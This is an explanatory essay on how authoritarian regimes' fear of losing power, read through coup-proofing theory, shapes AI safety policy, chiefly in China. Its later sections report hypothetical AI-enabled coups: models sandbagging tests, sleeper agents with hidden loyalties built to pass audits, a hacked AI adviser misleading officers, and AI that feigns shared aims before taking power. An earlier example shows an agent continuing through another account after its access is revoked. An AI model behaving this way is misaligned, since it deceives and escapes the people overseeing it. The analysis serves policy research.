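# How authoritarian regimes' fear of losing power shapes their AI safety policies

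## Two meanings of losing control

Authoritarian governments, those whose leaders were not chosen in fair and competitive elections, regulate artificial intelligence (AI) partly for the same reasons as democracies. They want software that does not leak personal data, crash cars or help criminals. They also have a reason of their own, because a new technology may strengthen people who want to take power from them. Rulers have long had this problem with armies and police forces, which protect them but could also overthrow them, and political scientists have written extensively about how rulers manage it. China is the main case for AI. The Chinese Communist Party governs alone, Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable models, and the party began to regulate the technology earlier than most governments did.

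In an authoritarian country, "losing control" of AI can mean two things. Loss of political control means that a ruler or ruling party loses power over people, information or armed force. Loss of human control means that an AI system acts in ways that no human, including the ruler, can correct or stop.

A chatbot can slightly weaken a regime's control over information while remaining under its developer's control. Alex Colville of the China Media Project (2025), a research group that follows Chinese media, asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in China's north-west. Two models, from DeepSeek and Zhipu, named no programmes and praised the government's care for all ethnic groups. Sample test questions for Chinese developers list Uyghur cultural preservation under "undermining national unity". If a chatbot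 had listed programmes, the Party would have lost a little control over information, but the company could still have retrained or withdrawn the model.

For the second meaning, suppose a firm has an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools, with little human direction) tidy its customer database. The agent starts deleting records the firm needs. A technician revokes its access, but it continues through another account whose password it found earlier. Until someone stops it, the firm has lost control of the agent, but no government has lost power.

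Some events would be losses of control in both senses. If the AI system that directs an army's drones stopped obeying anyone, the head of state would lose armed force and humanity would lose a means of correcting the system. Other events would be only political losses. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) summarises a warning from China's Ministry of State Security about networks that produce persuasive, human-sounding text so cheaply that they could threaten the Party's governing position. Every machine in such a network might still be under its operators' control.

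Researchers on AI risk usually use "losing control" to mean that humans lose control of AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition excludes a system that obeys only a dictator, however much harm the dictator does with it, because the system is still under somebody's control.

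*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active from passive loss of control, a division it takes from the same series of reports. In active loss, an AI system evades or opposes human oversight. In passive loss, people hand over important decisions to AI because their competitors do so or because they trust the results. Passive loss is awkward for an autocrat because it can begin with the ruler's own officials. If a ministry lets a model decide whom to promote or arrest, the ruler may lose power long before any system resists an order.

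Everyday usage is looser. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public sources might reveal loss of control, quotes an AI policy practitioner who says the term covers a "very wide spectrum", down to a chatbot that gets around a guardrail. By that definition, the Uyghur example would count as both kinds of loss, because the filter failed. The study also quotes a stricter test from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, that keeps the two kinds separate: whether the operator can still prevent unwanted outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state.

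*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A person, a political party or humanity as a whole can have this ability, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost control. Whoever is in control must be able to set and revise goals, and needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Any people or machines acting on their behalf must also have goals close enough to theirs.

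A ruling party fits this description. Informers and censors do the sensing, the leadership decides, the police and the army intervene, and the party is in trouble when its officers' goals diverge from the leadership's. In this framework, a ruler's difficulty with generals resembles humanity's difficulty with advanced AI, since in each case an agent strong enough to be useful may have goals of its own. This similarity is a reason to expect autocrats to treat AI as they have treated armies. The comparison is limited, though, because the framework is broad enough to count many ordinary failures as loss of control, and Chin and colleagues acknowledge that such losses have existed for a long time.

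### Regime security and types of autocracy

Regime security means that a ruler or ruling party stays in power. It is distinct from the safety of the country or its people, so a regime may remain secure through a famine but not through a peaceful transition to democracy.

A regime can also survive the fall of its ruler. When Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, in 1981, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same inner circle and the regime continued. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) catalogued 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and found that a dictatorship outlasts the fall of its dictator about half the time. It classifies regimes by who controls policy, the choice of leader and the security forces, and that control largely determines who can remove the ruler.

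| Type | Who holds power | Who can remove the ruler | Ousted rulers who met exile, prison or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalist | One person, civilian or military | No standing body; only plotters, rebels or invaders | 69 percent |
| Single-party | A ruling party that can at times constrain its leader | The party's inner leadership | 37 percent |
| Military | Officers who constrain one another | Fellow officers | Between the two |
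| Monarchical | A royal family | Senior members of the family | Between the two |

Military rulers lose power most often, at a rate of 16 to 20 percent a year depending on the data, compared with about 5 percent for monarchs. Personalist rulers have the most to fear from losing power, because their regimes usually collapse with them, leaving no party or professional army to protect them. Geddes and colleagues cite research finding that dictators who expect punishment are more likely to start wars. By the same reasoning, personalist rulers should be the most nervous about a technology that might help a rival. China is a single-party regime whose top leaders could in principle remove Xi Jinping, but he has gathered so much personal power since 2012 that this is hard to imagine.

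An army strong enough to defeat an uprising is also strong enough to overthrow the ruler. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine, 2022) calls this problem the guardianship dilemma and stresses that an army can also bring down a ruler without a coup, by standing aside during a mass uprising. Rulers respond with coup-proofing, measures that make it harder for the armed forces or other insiders to seize power.

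Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, found that the share of autocrats ousted by coups fell after the Cold War, while popular revolts became more common. Military regimes made up 38 percent of all autocracies between 1940 and 1990, but under 10 percent when the paper was written, soon after the Arab Spring of 2011. An autocrat now has to guard against popular revolt at least as carefully as against a coup. AI affects both threats. Chatbots and machine-written propaganda affect what citizens hear, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack, affect who commands force.

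### The word *anquan*

Official Chinese texts on AI often leave it unclear which kind of loss of control their drafters meant, in large part because *anquan* (安全) means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from hostile acts). English translators have to choose between the two. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft Chinese standard for generative AI, meaning AI that produces content such as text and images, as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The drafters' own English title used "security", but the translators preferred "safety" because they judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. Choosing "security" can also mislead. DigiChina's translation of an *AI Security White Paper* (2019) from a leading Chinese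 think tank opens its discussion of "security" with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which an English reader would associate with safety.

*Anquan* also has a political sense. According to Decoding China's *Security* (2025), a dictionary entry by J. Hellström, *guojia anquan* (state or national security) ultimately means security for the Party. China's 2015 National Security Law lists the state's power to govern first among the things to protect, and commits the state to the Party's leadership. A Chinese rule about AI *anquan* may therefore concern exploding batteries, foreign hackers, criticism of the Party, or all three. A draft standard on training data, translated by CSET, covers physical safety, disinformation and the censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule.

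Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure the difference using official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. They scored how much more often than chance two words appeared within fifteen words of each other, where 0 means chance and 1 means the words only ever occur together. "Safety" was most strongly associated with "health" in the European texts (0.517) and with "robustness" in the American texts (0.383). In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was most strongly associated with "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that Chinese policy treats AI as a matter of social order.

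The numbers only modestly support that conclusion. "Testing" comes close behind "stability", at 0.226, and "stability" may not refer to society at all. For example, the Interim Measures, China's 2023 rules for generative AI services offered to the public, require companies to provide a safe, stable and continuous service, which largely means keeping it running.

The ambiguity has led to disagreement. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, translated as "safety and security" in the English version. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw in it a surprising consensus between Chinese and Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe. Colville objects that the pledge probably uses the Party's meaning of the term, because ten of the signatories also contributed to a national standard whose list of 31 risks starts with violations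 of "core socialist values", the Party's official creed. *'AI safety' also means protection from authoritarian abuse*, published in Open Forum, goes further, arguing that the Chinese government has adopted a definition that puts regime security above human wellbeing. That may be a fair account of the government's priorities, but the 2023 draft also covered algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, which regulators elsewhere would recognise as risks. The tests and reports a rule requires of companies are better evidence of its purpose than the word in its title.

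### Who governs AI in China

A handful of bodies come up repeatedly in Chinese AI policy.

- The Party leadership, meaning the Politburo and its Standing Committee under Xi Jinping, sets the line that ministries and regulators follow.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an office of the Party as well as of the state, is the main regulator of online content and public AI services; developers must file a model with it before they offer the model to the public.
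- TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, turns policy into technical standards and also writes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guidance document.
- The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence service, and it watches dissidents at home as well as foreign spies. Its minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that hostile use of AI could endanger political and ideological security, as reported in Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026).
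- The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Party, to which it owes its loyalty ahead of the state.
- The main frontier AI labs, the organisations that build the most capable general-purpose models, are companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei.
- Two government-backed institutes, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, do research alongside them, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* counts both among the Chinese bodies that do work similar to that of the British and American AI safety institutes.

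### Does fear for the regime help?

A regime's wish to stay in power might also help keep advanced AI under human control. The physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark takes this hopeful view. In a 2024 CNBC interview, which Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024) reprints, he argued that Beijing would have reason not to build smarter-than-human AI even if the United States did not exist, "because they want to be in control".

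Fear of losing power gives rulers a reason to prevent AI that nobody could control, since they couldn't control it either. But they will act on that reason only if they believe the danger is real and fear it more than falling behind a foreign rival. That reason hardly applies to AI that works as intended. A ruling party can strictly regulate what chatbots say about Taiwan without learning anything about whether an AI agent will accept a shutdown command.

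An authoritarian ruler's interest in AI safety could therefore differ by type of risk. A ruler has good reason to want a reliable way to stop a runaway weapon. The same ruler may want to hide a hospital model's misdiagnoses, because the news would embarrass officials, and may prefer a surveillance system that citizens cannot challenge. Chinese regulation also differed by type of risk as of late 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites research that found the country's binding AI rules shared an emphasis on content safety, and adds that catastrophic risk from frontier AI had entered official policy mainly through non-binding documents.

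## Coup-proofing and its costs

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) borrows the strategist Edward Luttwak's description of a coup, in which plotters seize the state by infiltrating a small but critical part of its apparatus and using it to cut the government off from the rest. A ruler can prevent this without keeping the whole army weak, by ensuring that any small group trying to take the capital would meet another armed group with reasons to fight it.

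Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, studied Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Arab states had 55 attempted coups between 1949 and 1980, and about half succeeded. Quinlivan counts fifteen successful coups in Syria between 1949 and 1970, though other counts are lower. Hafez al-Asad seized power there in November 1970 and kept it until his death in 2000. Saddam Hussein, president of Iraq from 1979, survived a ruinous war with Iran, defeat in Kuwait and a popular uprising, and lost power only to an American-led invasion in 2003.

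### The methods

Rival armed forces are the most visible method of coup-proofing. Quinlivan calls them parallel militaries. They answer to the ruler through a separate chain of command, carry heavy weapons like the regular army's and sit close to the capital. They need only be able to fight whichever disloyal units reach the centre of government first, not win a civil war. Saudi Arabia's National Guard recruits from the tribes that supported Ibn Saud, the kingdom's founder, during a revolt in 1929. Under plans from the 1970s, the kingdom stationed the regular army at bases near the borders and put the Guard's main garrisons between those bases and the capital.

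Syria's rival forces faced each other in 1984. Asad had fallen seriously ill the previous year and suspected that his brother Rifaat wanted to succeed him. Rifaat commanded the largest force in Damascus, four brigades of Defence Companies, which Asad had created to protect the regime. Asad brought in the special forces, the Republican Guard and part of an armoured division with a loyal commander. The standoff lasted more than a month, until the brothers met and Rifaat gave way. Rival forces had prevented a takeover, but one of them had nearly carried it out. Saddam dealt with the same problem after the 1991 Gulf War by forming a Special Republican Guard, whose tasks included protecting the regime from the ordinary Republican Guard.

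Rulers also promote people who would fall with them. When the Baath Party took power in Iraq in 1968, three of the five members of its ruling council came from the town of Tikrit, and two of those were relatives. The leadership found this so embarrassing that in 1976 it banned public figures from using names that showed their tribe or home town. In Syria the Asads relied on their fellow Alawites, a religious minority of about 12 percent of the population.

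Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, Syria would have had 13.7 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. The United States has a little over two police officers per 1,000, and Northern Ireland needed about 20 security personnel per 1,000 during its conflict. A minority can therefore just about police a country, but it cannot supply a large army. The lower ranks of a single division, about 10,000 soldiers, would take every man of that age from a community of more than 70,000. A ruler with foreign enemies therefore has to arm people outside the trusted group and find other ways to control them.

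Purges remove officers who might plot, and rotation stops the others from building a personal following. In Syria, purges removed Kurdish officers after a coup in 1954, Sunnis after another in 1963, Druze after a failed coup of their own, and Isma'ilis, another religious minority, by 1969. By 1970 Alawites held nearly all the important positions. In December 1973, Mao Zedong made the commanders of eight Chinese military regions exchange posts, separating them from troops and local officials who had grown used to obeying them.

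A single powerful security service is a danger to the regime it serves. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the Baath Party's only security chief, nearly overthrew the Iraqi leadership. Iraq then multiplied its security agencies and gave them overlapping duties, so that they watched one another as well as the army. Quinlivan compares the result to a market with several sellers of security and one demanding buyer. The agents also could not safely change sides, because they had taken part in the regime's crimes. When Kurdish rebels captured a prison from 300 secret policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived.

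Political officers work inside military units. In the civil war after the 1917 revolution, the Bolsheviks needed the skills of former tsarist officers but did not trust them, so they placed party commissars beside the commanders to approve their orders. The closest parallel in Quinlivan's cases is Iraq's Military Security Service, whose 5,000 members were enough to put agents at every level of every formation. These agents could report a suspicious order but, unlike commissars, could not block it.

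The Soviet Union later helped its allies guard against their own armies. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (Casey 2020) examined all autocracies that depended on a great power between 1946 and 2010. Regimes sponsored by the Soviet Union were less likely to collapse, while American, British or French sponsorship had no association with survival. Casey argues that this is because Moscow imposed effective measures against coups on its clients and the Western powers did not. The measures may not explain the whole difference, because many Soviet clients also had a disciplined ruling party, which may have kept them in power in other ways.

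All three of Quinlivan's regimes also gave their regular officers a thorough military education, which Quinlivan thinks makes coups less likely. An officer who understands planning knows how many units a coup would need if the guard forces fought back. More units mean more conspirators and more messages between them, which give the security services more chances to discover the plot.

### Loyal agents or able ones

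Much of the theory assumes that abler officers are more dangerous, and that a ruler must therefore choose between able agents who may betray and loyal agents who perform worse. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled it in "Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011), which Gehlbach, a political scientist building on their work, calls the first model of its kind.

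In Egorov and Sonin's model, a dictator hires a vizier to deal with an enemy whose strength is uncertain. An able vizier is better at judging the enemy, and therefore also at judging when betraying the dictator would benefit him. A mediocre vizier is safer, and his loyalty costs less. The dictator does not hire a fool, who would waste resources on harmless enemies. They conclude that weak and vulnerable dictators are especially likely to sacrifice competence. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two later called it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work and is of little use for precise forecasts.

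McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, think that rulers do not have to choose between loyalty and competence. They object that a vizier's competence in Egorov and Sonin's model does not affect whether he can defeat the enemy, which is the main reason to hire an able general. They also point out that an outside threat remains after a successful coup, a fact most earlier writers on the guardianship dilemma had left out. Mali's army overthrew the president in March 2012, during a rebellion by Tuareg fighters, and still had to deal with the rebellion afterwards. A general who plans a coup therefore has to defeat the ruler's guards and then the enemy.

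Their model makes the point precisely. An army's strength, *S*, is the general's competence multiplied by the resources that the ruler gives him. It defeats an enemy of strength *T* with probability *S*/(*S* + *T*), and it defeats the ruler's own guard, which has strength 1, with probability *S*/(*S* + 1). Supreme power is worth 1 to the general, loyal service under a surviving regime is worth *b*, and attempting a coup costs *c*. The general's expected payoffs are:

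- if he stays loyal, *b* × *S*/(*S* + *T*);
- if he attempts a coup, *S*/(*S* + 1) × *S*/(*S* + *T*) − *c*.

As the threat *T* grows, the possible gains from both choices shrink towards zero, but the cost of the coup stays the same. A large enough threat therefore keeps any general loyal. Suppose the army is four times as strong as the ruler's guard, and *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.30, the values McMahon and Slantchev use for their graphs. If the enemy's strength is 1, a coup is worth 0.34 to the general and loyalty 0.20, so he rebels. If the enemy's strength is 4, a coup is worth 0.10 and loyalty 0.125, so he stays loyal.

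In McMahon and Slantchev's model, coups never happen if the ruler and the general both know how large a threat the enemy poses. The ruler hires the most capable general available and, if necessary, keeps him loyal by giving him fewer resources. McMahon and Slantchev therefore drop the assumption that both know the threat. Armies usually know more than rulers about the enemy, since finding out is part of their job. A ruler who expects a large threat builds a strong army, and the general rebels if he can see that the threat is small. A ruler who expects a small threat is safe from the general but exposed to the enemy.

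On this account, coups come from misjudging the threat and should be most common in long periods of peace. McMahon and Slantchev cite studies that found fewer coups during wars and international crises, although an army at war may simply have less opportunity to plot.

They also tested their claim about competence on Saddam's generals. Many of the loyalists who commanded Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980 did badly, and Saddam replaced them with better officers. If he had tolerated able men only because of the war, he would likely have removed them once it ended in 1988. Of the 27 other members of the high command in 1987 and 1988, 11 kept their posts and 8 won promotion. Two died, two retired and the fate of four is unknown. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept 76 percent of the survivors for at least two years. This counts against the idea that dictators prefer mediocre commanders whenever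 they don't need able ones, but the evidence covers one country over a short period, and Saddam still chose his commanders from the groups his regime favoured.

Paine argues that a competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to save the ruler from an uprising, even if it would never attempt a coup. Such an army is loyal only when a radical movement threatens everyone at the top, including the officers. McMahon and Slantchev's argument that a grave threat produces loyalty therefore holds only if the army would lose power with the ruler.

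The uprisings of 2011 broadly fit this pattern. Egypt's generals let Mubarak fall and took charge themselves, while Syria's Alawite commanders, who could not expect to hold power after Bashar al-Asad, mostly fought for him. In *Endgames*, Bou Nassif also traces officers' conduct that year to how rulers had coup-proofed their armies.

A worked example helps to compare these arguments. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no study. A ruler must choose a guard, who could be a general, a police chief or, for that matter, a company that runs the state's AI systems. A competent guard betrays the ruler with probability 0.2 and otherwise repels an outside attack with probability 0.9. A loyal but mediocre guard betrays with probability 0.05 and repels an attack with probability 0.5. An attack comes with probability *q*. The ruler survives if the guard does not betray and either no attack comes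 or the guard repels it:

- with the competent guard, the probability of survival is 0.8 × (1 − 0.1*q*);
- with the loyal guard, it is 0.95 × (1 − 0.5*q*).

The ruler is safer with the loyal guard until *q* reaches about 0.38, and safer with the competent one after that. McMahon and Slantchev's point suggests that the competent guard will betray less often when an attack is likely. If the probability of betrayal falls to 0.2 × (1 − *q*), the competent guard becomes the safer choice once *q* passes about 0.25.

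| Probability of attack (*q*) | Survival with the loyal guard | Survival with the competent guard | Survival with the competent guard, if betrayal falls as *q* rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

Paine's argument points the other way. Suppose the competent guard betrays with a fixed probability of 0.2 and also stands aside in some share of attacks. If that share is more than about a third, the loyal guard is the better choice even when an attack is certain. The ruler also has to estimate *q*, and the guard, who is often best placed to supply the estimate, may get more resources by exaggerating it.

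### Costs in war and at home

Quinlivan compared how two armies used the same new weapon in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Egypt and Syria each received several hundred Soviet T-62 tanks shortly before the war. Egypt gave them to the brigades that crossed the Suez Canal and led the attack. Syria gave them to the Republican Guard and to two divisions that it held back, so it made its first assault without its best tanks, when it had the advantage of surprise. The Guard then joined the battle as a single brigade among divisions, and seems to have lost much of its T-62 force when two battalions attacked on the third day. The Israelis rated its performance "very mediocre". The two fronts differed in other ways, so the allocation of tanks cannot fully explain how each army performed. Coup-proofing rulers tend to equip their most trusted units first, and some have also given such units custody of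 nuclear warheads.

On costs, Quinlivan mainly argues that individual guard units may fight well while the armed forces as a whole fight badly. Separate chains of command make it hard to put the right units in the right place, especially when events move faster than the plan. Iraq's army chief of staff in 1990 later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait without his knowledge. Units that a regime values mainly for their politics can perform even worse. Iraq's Popular Army, the Baath Party's militia, grew to perhaps 650,000 members during the war with Iran but frequently collapsed when the Iranians attacked.

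Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares how North and South Vietnam, and Iraq and Iran during their war of 1980 to 1988, promoted officers, trained units, organised command and managed information. South Vietnam had American money and weapons, yet most of its units fought worse than the North's, and Talmadge attributes much of the gap to a government that feared its own officers. Iraq's army improved during the war, after Saddam relaxed his controls. Culture and wealth do not easily explain the improvement, since neither had changed.

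Quinlivan's account of the Republican Guard fits that finding. The Guard began the Iran-Iraq War as a single large brigade meant to stop coups and had about seven brigades by 1986. In March 1987, at a meeting about the danger of defeat, Saddam and his commanders decided to expand it, and it grew to 28 brigades. A small circle from Tikrit could not fill so many brigades, so the regime transferred competent officers from the regular army and drafted college students. It still kept Guard units near Baghdad.

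Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt (2011) also compared each side's losses in wars between states up to 1999, and found that the side that had done more coup-proofing than its opponent tended to perform worse. Insecure governments may also run armies badly for other reasons, so the correlation does not show how much of the damage coup-proofing itself causes. Talmadge's comparison of the same army at different times is less open to this objection but covers far fewer cases.

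Coup-proofing may also make rebellion easier. Powell's *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* (2017) studies authoritarian regimes worldwide from 1971 to 2011. Such regimes often let the regular army weaken but keep well-armed guards, who should be able to defeat rebels. Powell argues that leaders who fear a coup are reluctant to use the guards against them, so coup-proofing contributes to rebellion mainly when the risk of a coup is high.

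The ruler may escape most of these costs. After Iraq lost the 1991 war and much of its army, an uprising spread from Basra, in the south, to Karbala, near Baghdad, in about six days. Baghdad stayed quiet, and Saddam ruled for another twelve years. At least two Republican Guard brigades had remained in or near the city, apparently untouched by the bombing, and the police had stayed at their posts.

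### Whether coup-proofing prevents coups

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested one method of coup-proofing, counterbalancing, which sets other security forces against the regular army. She assembled data on the security forces of many countries over time and examined sixteen coup attempts in detail, twelve of which failed. Counterbalancing made attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because soldiers in the other forces chose to resist, since a new military government might well disband them. Difficulty in coordinating the plot mattered less.

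Counterbalancing did not deter officers from attempting coups. De Bruin's later book, the subject of The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, reports that creating a new rival force raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin attributes this to resentment within the army. She acknowledges that rulers may instead create new forces because they already expect a coup. In the data, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. The case studies fit these results only in part. Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and their leaders survived, and Mali's president created a militia and was overthrown in 1968. But Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah, who created a presidential guard, was also overthrown in a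 coup, in 1966.

Researchers disagree about how much coup-proofing protects rulers. Powell (2012), as discussed by McMahon and Slantchev, found that parallel forces and extensive surveillance reduced both the risk of coups and their chance of success. Gutmann, who reviewed De Bruin's book, found little sign in his own research that counterbalancing prevents coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* (Albrecht, 2015) covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, including the countries that Quinlivan studied. Coups became rarer there, but Albrecht argues that officers were no less inclined to attempt them. Sophisticated coup-proofing stopped one coup from leading to the next and kept rulers in office longer, but they remained at considerable risk.

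On balance, this evidence indicates that coup-proofing helps a ruler defeat a coup more reliably than it makes officers loyal. But armed resistance to a coup can turn it into a war. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, though they are more likely to where the ruler has an armed counterweight to the army. She contrasts the bloodless 1963 coup in the Dominican Republic with the 1965 coup there, which escalated into a civil war.

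## What coup-proofing predicts for AI

Like an army, a frontier AI lab has a capability that a ruler needs, for the economy and increasingly for war, but cannot easily judge. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, coups happen because the general knows more than the ruler about the enemy. A lab's executives know more than the ruler about what their models can do, and probably also about how far ahead foreign rivals are. They could exaggerate the foreign lead to win money, chips or lighter rules, or hide their own strength. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes how a lab's leaders could tell a model to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

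Unlike an army, an AI lab has no weapons. The police can quickly arrest its founder, and its engineers have little reason to risk prison for their chief executive. A lab is also a business that has to please customers and investors and compete with other labs, and it may want nothing from politics except to be left alone. The government can hurt it with a tax inspection or by withholding a licence, neither of which would do much to control an army.

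A coup can succeed with little force. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that plotters succeed by making soldiers believe the coup has already succeeded, because soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. Plotters may seize a radio station, or summon the senior officers, announce that everyone present supports the coup and wait for nobody to object. Davidson thinks a tenth of the forces could be enough if the rest did nothing. A company that supplied an army's advice or communications might therefore influence whether a coup succeeds without owning any weapons. In one hypothetical scenario from Davidson and colleagues, most officers consult the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell the officers that the coup has broad support.

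Desertion, the other kind of disloyalty that Paine describes, is the more likely danger from a lab today. During an uprising, a company could desert the regime by letting its chatbot keep answering questions about the protests, or by being slow to help the police identify people. Its engineers, like Paine's competent officers, could expect to be just as useful to the next government.

The comparison changes when the lab's product is itself the guard. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), human security forces can restrain a government by overthrowing it or letting others do so, and by refusing particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints, which makes it attractive to rulers. But the old methods of securing a guard's loyalty do not work on software, which has no relatives, no shared guilt and no fear of prison. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, concludes from this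 that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. An AI agent that breaks the law cannot meaningfully stand trial, and it only simulates loyalty to the Party.

That conclusion is too quick. Rulers rely on locks, which feel no loyalty either. A ruler needs to be able to verify what the system will do, and Veitch assumes that autonomous AI will become impossible to predict or align. Davidson and colleagues leave that question open and consider both cases.

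### Three routes to a seizure of power

Davidson and colleagues say that future AI could help someone seize power in a democracy or an autocracy if it surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They write their remedies for democracies, and they do not estimate how many people would try to seize power.

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and clerks to carry out orders, and these people can refuse. A ruler who fears a coup could use advanced AI to replace them with systems that put his orders above everything else. Heads of state are often the formal commanders of the armed forces, which gives them an argument for this design. The alternative, a system that refuses illegal orders, would have to decide what is legal during a constitutional crisis, and few generals would trust software to do that. A war or other emergency could also cut short the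 checks that might reveal a system's loyalty to one person.

The ruler is more likely to be the victim when AI systems have hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues imagine a chief executive who replaces his staff with obedient AI systems, then orders them to build a successor that secretly serves him. That system builds the next generation the same way, until secretly loyal systems run the army's drones. The army may test the drones carefully, but their makers will have designed them to pass. By April 2025, researchers had already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide an aim until they can act on it. Davidson and colleagues thought then that such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that planting it unnoticed in a prominent model would be very difficult. They expect planting it to become easier once AI does most AI research, because fewer people will see the work.

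Exclusive access to the most capable AI could enable a coup even if the army has no robots. Access could become concentrated in a few labs because training costs are rising, a lab whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead, and governments may merge labs for security reasons. Within a lab, executives could demand unrestricted models that their staff are not allowed to use, then use them to hack military systems or develop weapons in secret. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which concerns models that labs use internally, lists similar mechanisms, but it takes them partly from Davidson and colleagues, so it is not independent support.

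The American company Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a forum post, predicts that any such monopoly on hacking abilities will be short, because competitors will probably match the model, and eventually so will models that anyone can download. A ruler would then not face a single lab with a lasting decisive advantage, but much smaller groups could attack the state's digital infrastructure.

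A plotter may also fail to control the AI systems, which might only pretend to share the plotter's aims and then take power for themselves once the coup succeeds. A ruler's fear of plotters and researchers' fear of losing human control therefore lead to some of the same work. To find a hidden loyalty, an auditor searches a model's internal workings, training data and code for an objective that the model conceals. The same search might find an aim that no human put there.

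All three routes remain hypothetical, and they depend on AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. Rulers may also be slow to act on a danger they have not experienced. Iraq multiplied its security agencies after its security chief nearly overthrew the leadership, but no AI lab has yet come close to overthrowing a ruler.

### Prediction 1: political tests come first for public-facing systems

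Autocrats now have to fear popular revolts at least as much as coups, and a chatbot talks to the people who might revolt. An official can easily check a chatbot by asking it about a banned subject and reading the answer, whereas finding a hidden loyalty takes specialists. A regime is therefore likely to demand political vetting earlier and more strictly than tests for other dangers. Political vetting means testing a model or its training data for politically forbidden content before release.

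Coup-proofing also predicts that the requirements will grow with the audience, so a model that runs one factory's machines should face much lighter political checks than a popular chatbot. Since March 2022, the CAC has required large platforms to file details of recommendation algorithms that can affect public opinion or "social mobilization" (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*).

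The prediction is wrong if the earliest and strictest tests concern something else, such as fraud or help with making weapons. Even if it is right, political vetting offers little protection against a coup, because labs use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them. A regime that tested only public products would reduce the threat from its citizens but remain exposed to the engineers who have early access.

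### Prediction 2: the ruler puts agents inside labs and keeps them dependent

Davidson and colleagues think that senior executives are the most serious insider threat, because they can demand permissions that nobody else has. Their remedies include code review by several people, separate teams for separate stages of development, and security strong enough to stop even the chief executive. A ruling party can also use an older remedy and place people in the company who report to it. These people can notice a suspicious meeting, much as Iraq's military security agents could notice a suspicious order. But they would need to be good engineers to find a loyalty hidden in a model's billions of parameters, and the ruler may trust good engineers least. The loyalty-competence trade-off therefore applies to the inspectors as well as to the lab.

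Coup-proofing theory also predicts that a ruler will stop any lab from acquiring the means to act alone, such as its own news outlets, armed robots or a founder with a political following. The theory is less clear about whether an autocrat would prefer one lab or several. Several labs could check one another's systems, as rival armed forces do. Davidson and colleagues warn that if there were only one national project, nobody outside it would have the skill to audit it, and one flaw or hidden loyalty could affect every system the government uses. They accept that merging the labs could slow the race between them and make it harder for foreigners to steal the models. A ruler could also watch a single project more closely. Either way, the theory predicts that an autocrat will not let a lab become dominant and remain independent.

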